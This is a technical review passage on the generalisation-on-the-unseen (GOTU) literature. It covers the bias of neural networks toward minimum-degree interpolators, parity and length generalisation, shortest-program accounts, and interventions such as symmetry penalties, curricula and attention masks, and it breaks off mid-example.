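Later theory covers transformers but does not prove that they prefer minimum-degree functions on an unseen domain. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, note that the evidence for this preference in transformers consists of experiments and results for much simpler models. Their theorem limits the error of a transformer that fits a Boolean target, and the limit is tighter for targets with few terms and low degree. But it assumes that training finds weights at least as small, and as insensitive to small changes, as those of a transformer they constructed by hand, and it does not show that SGD finds such weights. It also covers only new inputs from the training distribution,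 not an unseen domain.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, studied a simplified form of attention in which the weight one position gives another depends only on their positions, not on their contents. They proved that such models also learn minimum-degree interpolators, but with degree measured in building blocks that depend on how the model encodes positions, rather than in products of input bits. Two models trained on the same data can therefore learn different functions even if both prefer "low degree". The researchers conclude that the preference found by Abbe and colleagues does not hold for all models.

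### Parity on longer inputs

Networks that solve short problems often fail on longer problems of the same kind. Handling the longer ones is called length generalisation, and parity is a standard test of it. Abbe and colleagues used a version in which the number of bits stays fixed but no training input has more than r entries of −1. Parity is the product of the bits, and multiplying by +1 changes nothing, so the number of −1s acts as the length of the problem.

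This is a GOTU task, and its minimum-degree interpolator has a simple formula. Among any r + 1 bits of a training input, at least one is +1, so the product of (xi − 1) over those bits is zero. Multiplying this out expresses a product of r + 1 bits in terms of shorter products. Repeating the substitution removes every term with more than r bits from any target. There are as many terms with at most r bits as there are training inputs, and the equations for their coefficients have exactly one solution, so every target has exactly one interpolator of degree r or less.

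For the parity of k bits, where s of them are −1, that interpolator is

1 − 2C(s, 1) + 4C(s, 2) − … + (−2)^r × C(s, r)

where C(s, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from s. If s is at most r, this is the full binomial expansion of (1 − 2)^s, which is the correct parity. On longer inputs the sum stops too early. With three bits and r = 1, the formula is 1 − 2s, so its outputs for zero to three entries of −1 are 1, −1, −3 and −5, while the parity is 1, −1, 1 and −1. With two bits and r = 1, it is the familiar x1 + x2 − 1.

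For k greater than r, the average squared error over all inputs is greater than

C(k − 1, r)²

because the interpolator's constant term is C(k − 1, r) or its negative, whereas parity has no constant term. (The last line of the published proof misprints r as r + 1.) For fifteen bits and r = 10, the bound is just over a million, although the training data include 94 percent of all inputs. A function that always answered 0 would have an error of 1.

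The interpolator's output has the same sign on every withheld input, meaning every input with more than r entries of −1. Judged by sign alone, it is wrong on inputs with r + 1 such entries, right on those with r + 2, and so on alternately. For fifteen bits and r = 10, it is right on 470 of the 1,941 withheld inputs, or 24 percent.

The strangest case is r = 14, where the only missing input is the one with fifteen −1s. The minimum-degree interpolator outputs 32,767 there instead of −1. To avoid one term of degree 15, it uses all 32,767 lower-degree terms, each with a coefficient of 1 or −1. By almost any measure of simplicity other than degree, parity is the simpler function. The theorem about random features does not predict that a model would learn the minimum-degree interpolator here, because the theorem requires a target that ignores most of the input bits, and parity depends on all of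 them.

Abbe and colleagues trained an MLP with four hidden layers on the parity of fifteen bits, with r set to 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and also on all inputs for comparison. As r decreased, the learned coefficient of the full parity shrank and the coefficients of low-degree terms grew. Both changes are in the direction the theory predicts. But the minimum-degree interpolator has a parity coefficient of exactly zero for every r below 15, so the gradual decline suggests that the network's preference for low-degree functions is weaker than the theory assumes.

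A network can also fail on longer parities because it cannot represent them, whatever functions training favours. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, studied single-layer transformers whose feed-forward part has h hidden units. No choice of weights makes such a network compute parity correctly on all inputs of a given length above h + 1. The MLP in the fifteen-bit experiment was wide enough to represent the target, so this explanation does not apply to it.

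For tasks that their transformers could represent, Zhu and Chiang calculated what fraction of all weight settings, within fixed limits, gives the right answer on every input of a given length. This measure does not use degree. Across three tasks, the faster the fraction shrank as inputs got longer, the worse the trained networks did at ten times the training length. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent for reporting the first symbol, where the fraction was constant, and fell to about 60 percent for looking up the symbol at a given position.

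Long enough training inputs can remove the ambiguity. According to *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), two transformers with fixed numerical precision that agree on all strings up to a certain length agree on strings of every length. If such a transformer can compute the target, any other that fits the target exactly on all strings up to that length is therefore also correct on longer ones. The guarantee covers only exact fits and does not show that SGD will find one.

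A few long examples may also help. Chen and colleagues point to earlier work where adding a tiny fraction of long sequences to the training data greatly improved length generalisation, and suggest that these examples prevent the network from learning an overly simple function. In the parity task, one extra input with r + 1 entries of −1 rules out the old minimum-degree interpolator, which is wrong on all such inputs. The network still need not learn parity, because a function of degree r + 1 fits all the data.

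## Which functions trained networks choose on unseen inputs

Abbe and colleagues tested whether networks that the theorems don't cover also prefer low-degree functions. They trained a transformer, an MLP and a mean-field network, alongside a random features model, and computed the coefficients of the functions they learned. The transformer and the random features model mostly learned the minimum-degree interpolator, and the MLP and the mean-field network learned mixtures. In later experiments, transformers learned other functions under some conditions.

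### Three targets on fifteen bits

The training set contained every fifteen-bit input outside the unseen domain. The transformer had twelve layers, and every position could attend to every other. The researchers trained it with Adam and the other models with SGD until the squared error was below 0.01. They then calculated each network's coefficients from its outputs on all 32,768 inputs and averaged the results over ten runs.

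| Target | Never in training | Minimum-degree interpolator | Its GOTU error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2 − 1.25x2x3 + 1.5x1x3 | x1x2x3 = −1 | x3 − 1.25x1 + 1.5x2 | 19.25 |
| x1x2 | x1 = x2 = −1 | x1 + x2 − 1 | 16 |
| x1x2x3 + x2x3x4 + … + x15x1x2 | x1 = x2 = x3 = −1 | The same sum with x1x2x3 replaced by x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3 − x1 − x2 − x3 + 1 | 64 |

For the first target, the product of any two of the three bits equals the third bit on the training inputs and the negative of the third bit on the withheld inputs. The minimum-degree interpolator therefore has the right magnitude but the wrong sign on every withheld input. The third target doesn't change when all the bits move one place around a circle. Abbe and colleagues included it to test whether any network would learn a function with this symmetry instead of the minimum-degree interpolator, which lacks it.

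On all three targets, the transformer and the random features model gave the replaceable terms coefficients close to zero, though the random features model kept a small share of them, as expected for inputs of only fifteen bits. On the third target, the transformer's squared error over all inputs was 8.14, with a standard deviation of 0.9. One input in eight is withheld, so the minimum-degree interpolator would have an error of 64/8 = 8. A network that only got the sign of x1x2x3 wrong on those inputs would have an error of 0.5, so the transformer's failure closely matches the predicted one.

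The MLP and the mean-field network leaked, keeping part of the higher-degree terms. Abbe and colleagues repeated the second task with forty bits, training on 32,768 random inputs because the full set was far too large. The extra irrelevant bits reduced the random features model's leakage but hardly affected the other three models. This makes sense because those three can learn which bits matter, whereas the random features model has a fixed first layer. None of the models recovered the three-voter majority rule on forty bits, where the transformer leaked slightly and the MLP and the mean-field network leaked considerably more.

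### Learning rates and short inputs

When Abbe and colleagues trained the MLP on x1x2, larger learning rates, meaning larger training steps, produced more leakage. Leakage stayed below 0.5 up to a rate of 0.2, above which the network could not be trained. A network with leakage L outputs −3 + 4L on the withheld inputs, so all of these networks gave an answer below −1 where the right answer is +1. A test that checked only the sign would therefore have missed the effect of the learning rate.

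Short inputs can also weaken the preference. On the parity of four bits with x1 frozen, the transformer almost recovered the full parity when the input consisted of just those four bits, although x2x3x4 fits the training data equally well. Adding a few irrelevant bits made the coefficient of the full parity fall rapidly, and the transformer learned x2x3x4 instead. On x1x2, the transformer stayed close to x1 + x2 − 1 even with very few irrelevant bits, while the random features model kept more of the product, as expected.

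Adding irrelevant bits in this experiment also enlarges the training set, which might itself have caused the shift. Four bits with one frozen give only eight training inputs, and each added bit doubles that number. Irrelevant bits are also not always necessary, since the third target in the table depends on all fifteen bits and the transformer still replaced x1x2x3. Abbe and colleagues point out that this target's degree and unseen domain are small relative to the length of the input.

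### Causal attention

The main experiments used attention in both directions and position embeddings, which are learned numbers that mark where each bit stands. Most large language models instead use causal attention, where each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues ran a further test that changed both the attention and the position embeddings. The target was the product of two of sixteen bits, with one of the two frozen at +1. The minimum-degree interpolator is then the other bit alone, and leakage is the coefficient of the product.

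| Bits multiplied | Frozen bit | Leakage without position embeddings | Leakage with position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 15 and 16 | 15 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 15 and 16 | 16 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3 and 9 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 3 and 9 | 9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 and 14 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 and 14 | 14 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Causal attention without position embeddings removed the preference in two of the eight placements. In both, the frozen bit is at one end of the input and the other relevant bit is next to it. The researchers leave the explanation to future work.

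These two networks did not recover the target. A network with a leakage of 0.55 outputs 0.45x2 + 0.55x1x2, which is −0.1x2 when x1 = −1. The right answer there is −x2, so the output has the right sign but only a tenth of the right size. The nearly equal split between the two terms resembles what linear regression does with a frozen bit.

Abbe and colleagues consider causal attention an unnatural choice for bits that have no order. But the results with position embeddings are probably more relevant to language models, most of which represent position in some way. In those results, the preference for low degree was strong in seven of the eight placements.

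### The same tasks in 2026

In August 2026, Ma and colleagues reran these tasks with smaller, four-layer transformers as a baseline for the attention masks they were testing. They trained each unmodified network five times. On the two-bit product, the networks got every training input right and every withheld input wrong, which Ma and colleagues interpret as convergence to the minimum-degree interpolator.

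The squared errors suggest that the networks instead learn a mixture of the minimum-degree interpolator and the target function. If the leakage L is the target's weight in that mixture, a network's squared error is (1 − L)² times the interpolator's. The leakage estimates in the table are calculated from this relation.

| Target | Error of the minimum-degree interpolator | Measured error | Implied leakage |
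|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2, over all inputs | 4 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| Majority of three, over all inputs | 1 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| x1x2 − 1.25x2x3 + 1.5x1x3, over withheld inputs | 19.25 | 14.98 | 0.12 |

For the two-bit product, an error of 1.41 corresponds to an output of about −1.4 on the withheld inputs, not −3. The preference for low degree remains, since every implied leakage is below one half, but it is much weaker than in the original transformer. The fourth task, the cyclic sum, gives no clean estimate because the networks had not fully learned the training data.

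The higher leakage may come from a higher learning rate. Ma and colleagues started at 0.001, whereas *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* reports a rate of 0.00001 for the original experiment on the two-bit product. The networks also differed in size, so the comparison cannot show which difference caused the higher leakage.

The five networks averaged 60 percent accuracy on withheld majority inputs, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Four networks at 50 percent and one at 100 would give almost exactly these figures. A network scores 50 percent if its leakage is below one half and 100 percent if it is above, so probably only one of the five had leakage above one half. The 60 percent mean does not describe a typical network.

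### The shortest program

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjectured that a transformer trained until it fits its data tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits. They measure simplicity by program length rather than by degree. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, a programming language designed to describe what transformers can compute. Each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer, and the language has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Programs can compare positions in the input or move to the next one, but they cannot do arithmetic with positions.

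Choosing simple functions could lead to correct answers on longer inputs, as in the task of counting from one number to another. A short program for this task reads the two numbers, looks at the last number written, and either adds one or stops. The program works the same way at any sequence length, so a network that learns it from short sequences can also handle long ones. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly at a length of 100.

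Zhou and colleagues found similar results for three other tasks with short programs: sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying a string without repeated symbols. The networks failed on three tasks without short programs. On addition and parity, they did no better than chance when the input was five or more symbols longer than in training, and they also failed to copy strings with repeated symbols.

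This agreement is partly built in, because the researchers left out of RASP-L operations that they thought would be hard for transformers to learn. A better test is to change a task so that its program gets shorter. The researchers added markers that label the digits and had the network write each sum from last digit to first, so that it could work out every carry from the digit it had just written. Most runs then solved 50-digit additions with the longest possible carries, provided the training examples had more than about 40 digits. With the same markers but the digits in the usual order, no run did. Earlier researchers had noticed that reversed addition is easier, so this was not an entirely new prediction, but program length does explain it. Degree does not obviously explain it, since degree is defined for functions with a fixed number of inputs.

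Zhou and colleagues also tested the two accounts against each other on a Boolean AND, which is true only if every input bit is true. The transformers learned what Zhou and colleagues identify as the shortest RASP-L program, not the minimum-degree interpolator. The two can differ when one bit is always true in training. The minimum-degree interpolator ignores that bit, but a program that checks whether any input is false treats all positions alike and would need extra steps to skip one. The program therefore still gives the right answer when that bit is false.

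Abbe and colleagues reply that such results are "boundary cases", because the AND depended on every bit of the input. They expect the preference for low degree to return once the input has enough irrelevant bits, as it did for the four-bit parity. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from parities, not from the AND.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) raises a more general doubt about whether transformers will learn the functions that RASP shows they can compute. A large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations together, so training may not find a short program even if one exists.

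The program account is also hard to apply to most of the GOTU tasks. To compute x1x2 from fifteen bits, a program first has to pick out the two bits. It can then either multiply them, or add them and subtract 1, and neither program is clearly longer. Degree gives a definite prediction in this case.

### Inputs with more than two values

*On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, by Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, studies inputs that can take more than two values. In one experiment, each of fifteen inputs was −1, 0 or 1, and the target was x1x2. At least one of x1 and x2 was 1 in every training example, so x1 + x2 − 1 also fits the training data, as it does for bits.

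A transformer trained with a learning rate of 0.0001 did not learn that function. Its coefficients settled close to

(x1 + x2 + x1x2 − x1² − x2² + x1²x2²)/2

which has degree 4. The formula looks complicated, but for these three values it always equals the smaller of x1 and x2. The table shows what it gives on the withheld combinations.

| x1, x2 | Target | x1 + x2 − 1 | Learned function |
|---|---|---|---|
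| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, −1 or −1, 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The transformer learned a function of higher degree than either the target or the sum. But the rule "the smaller of the two" is about as short as a rule can be. Taking a minimum is a basic operation in RASP-L, so the result fits the shortest-program account better than the low-degree one.

Copying from neighbours would also explain this result, because giving each withheld combination the label of the closest training combination produces exactly the answers in the last column. For example, the nearest training combination to (0, −1) is (1, −1), which has the label −1. Pushkin and colleagues mention the influence of nearby training examples as an open question, and this experiment cannot distinguish that influence from a preference for short programs.

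The function that returns the smaller of two inputs also applies to bits. It gives −1 on (−1, −1), which corresponds to a leakage of exactly one half. The networks of Ma and colleagues gave about −1.4, which is closer to this function's output than to that of the minimum-degree interpolator. That may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to test low degree against specific alternatives as well as against the target.

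The learning rate matters here too. At a rate of 0.00001, the transformer's coefficients had not settled after six million steps, although the coefficient of x1x2 seemed likely to end up the largest. In an easier task, the target was the constant 1, x1 was always 1 in training, and the inputs had five possible values. The transformer ignored x1 and learned the constant.

Random features models showed almost the opposite pattern. When the target was x1x2 and the inputs were normally distributed instead of integers, they came close to x1 + x2 − 1 with all four activations tested. With ReLU, for example, the coefficient of x1x2 was only 0.04. But they can fail on the constant target, as in the earlier example, where a model with the activation (1 + z)² approaches 0.6 + 0.4x1.

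The squares of the irrelevant inputs cause this failure. Each feature, multiplied out, contains the constant 1 and the square of every input times a squared random weight. These squares are constant if the inputs are bits, but they vary if the inputs have three or more values, and the output weights must then cancel them. The squared random weights in each feature add up to almost exactly 1, so cancelling the squares also cancels nearly all of the constant. The remaining constant has an average squared coefficient only 1.5 times that of x1, and the model divides the label between the constant and x1 in that ratio, 0.6 to 0.4.

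The preference for low degree remains if the values are coded as roots of unity, which are evenly spaced points on a circle. With three values these are 1, ω and ω², where ω is one third of the way around the circle from 1. Multiplying two of them adds their angles, so ω³ = 1. The researchers proved that a random features model with complex random weights approaches an interpolator of the lowest possible degree, under the same kind of limit as in the theorem for bits. The squares of complex random weights average zero, so cancelling the squared inputs no longer removes the constant.

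Suppose the target is x1x2 and at least one of the two inputs equals 1 in every training example. The only interpolator of degree 1 is again x1 + x2 − 1. On the withheld input (ω, ω), the target is ω², or about −0.5 − 0.87i, where i is the square root of −1. The model's output approaches 2ω − 1, or about −2 + 1.73i, which is not one of the three allowed values. The coding therefore makes the model's behaviour predictable but not correct. The theorem does not cover transformers.

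### Parity with wrong labels

All the tests so far withheld a region and used correct labels. In *Sometimes less is more*, published in October 2026, Alasdair Paren instead trained networks on random inputs, sometimes with a share of the labels wrong. The target was the parity of half the input bits, and the network had to learn which half. A network could fit such data by learning the parity or by memorising the examples, so the test shows which it tends to do.

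An MLP and a causal transformer each learned the parity of eight out of sixteen bits perfectly from 8,000 correctly labelled examples, which cover at most an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs. Copying labels from neighbouring inputs cannot explain this success, because half of the inputs that differ from a given input by one bit have the opposite label. Both networks learned the parity rather than memorising the examples, despite the parity's high degree.

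When some labels were wrong, the MLP often memorised them, while the transformer more often learned the underlying parity. The transformer had more trouble than the MLP with parities of many bits. Within 10,000 training steps, the MLP reliably learned parity on inputs of up to sixteen bits, and ten times as much data raised that limit to twenty-two. The transformer did worse when given more than 8,000 examples.

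| Examples (18 bits) | Training steps | Transformer's training accuracy | Transformer's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 10,000 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

The two failures in this table have different causes. With 2,400 examples, the transformer fitted nearly all of its training data but did no better than chance on new inputs, so it had memorised the examples. With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, it had not yet learned anything, so its test accuracy can't show which interpolator it would choose. It learned the parity when trained for 100,000 steps.

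Paren concludes that transformers are more biased towards simple functions than MLPs, which agrees with the lower leakage that Abbe and colleagues found. But architecture may not be the only cause of the difference, because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights. Paren also trained it with a penalty on large weights and with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. Both techniques discourage memorisation, and the MLP had neither. Paren used Adam and a variant of it rather than SGD, partly because SGD performs poorly on parity.

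### Infinitely wide transformers

Running time is another measure of how simple a function is. Davidovich and Ringel (2026) studied which algorithms an infinitely wide transformer can learn in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*. Such a network can represent essentially any function, so if it fails to learn one, the cause must be its inductive bias.

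They define a strict standard of success, which they call capturing a task. The network first trains on a fixed number of examples up to some size T0. For each larger size T, it may then train on only

C × log(T/T0)

additional examples, where C is a constant, and it must still be right with the same high probability. Going from size 100 to 200 therefore allows as many extra examples as going from 100,000 to 200,000 would add to the total. A network that had to relearn the task at each size would need far more.

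Their main theorem treats the network as an algorithm. In the lazy regime, where the hidden layers barely change, the output of an infinitely wide network is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training examples. A computer can estimate each similarity in time proportional to T³, and the number of training examples grows only logarithmically, so the whole calculation takes little more than T³ steps. If the network has captured a task, this calculation solves the task for most inputs. The network therefore cannot capture a task that no algorithm can solve that quickly. If finite networks approach the infinite one fast enough, the limit falls to about T² and also applies to the rich regime, where the hidden layers adapt to the task. Davidovich and Ringel assume this fast approach rather than prove it for transformers in general.

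In experiments, ordinary finite transformers learned to sort, and to find an earlier occurrence of a symbol and copy what followed it. On average, they also learned to search for a three-symbol string, though individual runs varied. They failed to parse sentences from a formal grammar, which the T² limit rules out. They also failed to find shortest paths and minimum cuts in networks of connected points, even with 40 layers, although both problems have algorithms fast enough to satisfy the limit.

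The theorem therefore sets an upper limit on running time but does not rank the functions within that limit. Parity is also well within it, because a program can compute parity in one pass through the input, yet the transformers of Zhou and colleagues could not extend it to longer inputs without writing down intermediate steps. Davidovich and Ringel conjecture that infinitely wide transformers mostly favour simple functions of a few inputs. That would be a much tighter restriction than the limit on running time, and closer to the preference for low degree.

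## Changing what networks learn on unseen inputs

Several groups have tried to make networks give the intended answers on an unseen domain. The training examples cannot determine those answers, because the target and the minimum-degree interpolator both fit every example. If changing a network's loss or design improves its answers there, the change either added information about the target or shifted the network's bias towards an interpolator that happened to be the one the tester chose.

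### Penalising sensitivity to order

Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on a cyclic target, x1x2x3 + x2x3x4 + … + x15x1x2, which stays the same when the input bits are rotated. When the training data left out the inputs that have x1 = x2 = x3 = −1, the transformers lost this symmetry. The researchers added a penalty to the loss for changing the output when the input bits are reordered, averaged over all possible reorderings. The squared error over all inputs fell from 8.14 to 0.95.

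Symmetry helps here because it supplies nearly all the missing labels. Rotating a withheld input until a +1 reaches one of the first three places gives a training input with the same label. This works for every withheld input except the all-−1 input, so a learner that treats all rotations of an input alike could get 4,095 of the 4,096 withheld labels from the training set.

The penalty covers all reorderings of the input, but the target is symmetric only under rotation. For an input with two −1s, the target is 11 if they are next to each other and 3 if they are at least three places apart. A network that avoided the penalty completely would have to give both kinds of input the same output, so it could not fit the training data. This conflict may account for some of the remaining error, which is still almost twice that of a network that only gets the sign of x1x2x3 wrong on the withheld inputs.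 But the large improvement suggests that the network did badly on the original test because it lacked an assumption about symmetry, rather than because it could not compute the target.

### Inputs with few −1s first

The Degree-Curriculum algorithm, also by Abbe and colleagues, changes the order of the training examples:

1. Choose a series of increasing limits on the number of −1s in an input. The last limit is the full length of the input.
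2. Train on the examples within the first limit until the loss falls below a chosen threshold.
3. Raise the limit, continue training from the current weights, and repeat until the training set includes every example.

The curriculum made a network learn a parity on 16 bits faster. On 30 bits, it let a network learn a parity that ordinary training failed to learn.

Parity is hard to learn from random inputs because it has no correlation with any product of fewer bits, so a network gets no credit for partial progress. The first stage removes this obstacle. If no input has more than one −1, the parity of k bits equals

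x1 + x2 + … + xk − (k − 1)

which has degree 1. A network can learn this function easily, and in doing so it finds out which bits matter. Inputs with two −1s then show that the function is wrong, and a correction of degree 2 repairs it. Each later stage requires terms of only slightly higher degree.

The algorithm therefore exploits the preference for low degree without removing it. Its last stage includes all kinds of input, and according to the paper's appendix, these runs have "no unseen domain". Stopping at an earlier limit would recreate the parity test with a cap on the number of −1s, where the minimum-degree interpolator is badly wrong on inputs above the cap.

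The curriculum also needs suitable examples. Only 4,526 of the roughly one billion 30-bit inputs have three or fewer −1s, about one in 237,000, so a random training set of ordinary size would contain almost none. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, studied data that mix sparse and dense inputs. They proved that in some cases a two-layer ReLU network can learn a parity of many bits if it trains on the sparse inputs first. In those cases, any fully connected network trained by noisy gradient descent on the same mixture in no particular order needs more steps, even if it is wider or deeper.

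Changing the starting weights can also make a parity learnable if it covers all the bits. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns the full parity efficiently, without a curriculum, if each first-layer weight starts at +1 or −1, chosen at random. With normally distributed starting weights, noisy gradient descent does no better than guessing in any reasonable number of steps.

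The reason is that when the weights are all +1 or −1, the weighted sum w · x equals d minus twice the number of places where w and x differ. Whether that number is even or odd determines the parity of x, up to a sign that depends only on w. Every hidden unit therefore receives a sum that already determines the parity, and training only has to combine the units correctly. Normally distributed weights blur the sums and destroy this information, and the proof for +1 and −1 tolerates blurring only up to about 1/d. The result extends to parities that omit a few bits, but not to a parity of half the bits, so a curriculum may still be useful there.

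### Restricting attention

Ma and colleagues changed the transformer itself. Attention computes a score for each pair of positions and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, an operation called softmax. They add a mask M, a table with one adjustable number per pair:

attention weights = softmax(scores + log σ(M))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) lies between 0 and 1. The effect is to multiply each pair's weight by σ(M) before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. An entry of +20 leaves a pair practically unchanged, and an entry of −20 reduces its weight by a factor of about 500 million.

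The researchers used a different mask for each target. The mask for x1x2 lets only the first two positions interact, and the mask for the cyclic sum connects triples. They also tried two existing methods for building the same patterns into the starting values of the weights that produce the scores. The table gives average accuracy on withheld inputs over five runs.

| Target | Unmodified | Pattern in starting weights (two methods) | Mask |
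|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2 | 0% | 0% and 0% | 100% |
| Cyclic sum | 4% | 59% and 0.2% | 99% |
| Majority of three | 60% | 64% and 70% | 100% |

Ma and colleagues define the loss as the mean squared error over all test inputs, but they do not define accuracy, which may not be the share of outputs with the right sign. In one control, they used a mask that training could not alter. On x1x2, four of the five runs scored 100 percent on withheld inputs and one scored zero. If zero meant that every withheld output had the wrong sign, each of those outputs would have a squared error of at least 1. Because a quarter of the inputs are withheld, the failed run's loss would be at least 0.25, and the average over the five runs would be at least 0.05. The reported average is 0.029, so either accuracy requires an output close to the right value, or the two figures come from different points in training.

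The main result also holds when measured by loss instead of accuracy. With the adjustable mask, the average loss was about 0.01 on each of the three targets, compared with 1.41, 4.00 and 0.35 for the unmodified networks.

The mask worked less well on the fourth target, x1x2 − 1.25x2x3 + 1.5x1x3, where it reduced the squared error on withheld inputs from 14.98 to 5.44. A network that always answered zero on those inputs would have an error of 4.81, so the mask stopped the network from giving confident wrong answers but did not make it learn the target.

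### Why the mask survives training

The mask and the starting weights produced almost identical attention patterns before training, except on the cyclic sum, where the starting weights matched the intended pattern more closely. Ma and colleagues then measured how far each pattern drifted during training, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. By the end, the divergence was between 2.2 and 2.9 for the patterns set by the starting weights, and at most 0.21 for those set by the masks. Most of the larger drift happened within the first 10 of 90 passes through the data.

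They attribute the difference to the gradient. The gradient for a mask entry m includes the factor σ(−m), which is about two billionths for an open pair with m = 20. The attention weight also multiplies the gradient, and it is tiny for a closed pair, so both kinds of entry receive very small gradients. These factors don't shrink the gradients of the weights that produce the scores, and those weights also have to adapt to the contents of the input.

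Small gradients may not be the whole reason, because Adam scales up the steps for parameters with small gradients. But an Adam step is rarely much larger than the learning rate. With about 96 batches per pass and a rate of at most 0.001, an entry can move by only about 9 in 90 passes. A pair that starts at −20 will therefore stay closed even if the training data favour opening it. Weaker masks don't have this margin:

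| Starting entries | Advantage of an open pair over a closed one | x1x2 | Cyclic sum | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 2.7 times | 0% | 20% | 70% |
| ±5 | 148 times | 0% | 92% | 90% |
| ±10 | 22,000 times | 59% | 97% | 100% |
| ±20 | 485 million times | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The percentages are accuracies on withheld inputs. On the two-bit product, the mask works reliably only when it almost completely forbids what it masks. A random or all-zero mask did not consistently help, so the benefit comes from the mask's pattern rather than the extra parameters.

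It is less clear why the pattern works on x1x2. The target and x1 + x2 − 1 depend on the same two bits, so a mask that lets only those bits interact allows either function. Ma and colleagues suggest that attention should select the relevant bits and the fully connected layers should combine them, but they do not prove that this favours the product.

The two functions also give identical training labels, so if the tester had chosen x1 + x2 − 1 as the target, the same mask would have made generalisation worse. The jump from 0 to 100 percent shows that a transformer's design can change which of the functions that fit the training data it learns, but not that the masked network reasons better about unseen inputs.

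### Building in the answer

One objection is that both the penalty and the masks use knowledge of the target. The majority mask is an especially clear case. Ma and colleagues noted that the minimum-degree interpolator uses products of two bits, and they blocked interactions between positions to keep the network from learning that interpolator. They acknowledge that their method is "in effect an oracle assumption", since the right pattern may not be known in advance.

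The researchers reply that people often know which parts of a problem interact. Anyone designing a network for addition knows that digits in the same column belong together, even without knowing any particular sum. With a mask based on this knowledge, a transformer trained on 0.4 percent of all pairs of three-digit numbers got 60 percent of the remaining sums right, compared with 1 percent for an unmodified one. For multiplication, with 3 percent of the pairs used for training, the mask raised accuracy from 6.5 to 77.5 percent. The test pairs were selected at random, so these experiments show faster learning rather than success on an unseen domain. They also show that a mask can be useful when the designer knows the structure of a problem but not its answers. The researchers concede that such structure is much less obvious in language.

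Abbe and colleagues make a similar case for symmetry, which many reasoning tasks have. A designer may know that a voting rule treats all voters alike before knowing what the rule is. Assuming symmetry also reveals much less than specifying the target. A cyclic function of fifteen bits can still take any value on each of 2,192 groups of inputs, and the network has to learn those values from the training data. But symmetry can be too weak to help. Swapping x1 and x2 leaves both x1x2 and x1 + x2 − 1 unchanged, so symmetry between these bits cannot help a network learn the product rather than the sum.

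A designer who does not know the right structure could try to learn it from data. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, replaced the fixed nonlinear functions in a transformer with adjustable curves. They fitted the curves to one task, then trained new networks from scratch with the curves frozen. On several algorithmic tasks, the new networks learned faster and gave more consistent results across runs. But these gains mostly carried over only between closely related tasks, such as addition with the digits in normal and reversed order. Many of the tuned designs did worse than a standard transformer on other tasks.

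In one experiment, Teney and colleagues wanted networks to copy longer sequences than they had trained on. They trained the weights on lengths 2 to 10 but fitted the curves on lengths up to 15, which improved accuracy at lengths 16 to 20 without solving the task. Because the design drew on examples outside the range used to train the weights, the result supports a milder form of the objection. Information about unseen cases has to come from some source, and a design that suits one target may hurt performance on another.

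Sometimes the training data contain the missing information indirectly. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained small transformers to predict a row of bits that changes in steps, where each new bit depends on the bits around its position. Under one rule, each new bit is the parity of three neighbouring bits. Gray chose one of the eight possible three-bit patterns and ignored the network's errors wherever that pattern occurred. The network had to predict four successive steps from its own earlier predictions, so a wrong answer for the withheld pattern caused later errors at positions that did count.

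With this indirect evidence, 8 of 80 runs recovered the missing answer after 50 passes through the data. For the patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 longer runs succeeded. Results were more reliable for a rule with five-bit neighbourhoods: with 8 of its 32 patterns withheld, all ten runs succeeded, averaging 96.7 percent accuracy on those patterns. When the network predicted only one step, no run succeeded, and average accuracy was 63.1 percent, about what a constant guess would achieve.

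Gray also checked that two steps of data completely determine the withheld answers, while one step does not determine them at all. The networks trained on several steps, unlike those in Generalization on the Unseen, therefore did not have to choose between interpolators that fit the data equally well. Their success is evidence that gradient descent can learn a high-degree rule from indirect evidence, and that failures on an unseen domain need not come from an inability to compute parity.

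### When many tasks share hidden variables

The interventions so far either work against the preference for low degree or use it only to speed up learning. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, asked when the preference could itself lead to correct answers on unseen inputs. They define a world model as an internal representation of the hidden variables that generate the data. They assume that a network minimises total degree, which is the sum of the degrees of the functions that compute its internal representation and those that compute its answers from that representation.

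A small example shows how this works. Suppose three hidden bits z1, z2 and z3 produce the observed bits

x1 = z1, x2 = z1z2, x3 = z2z3

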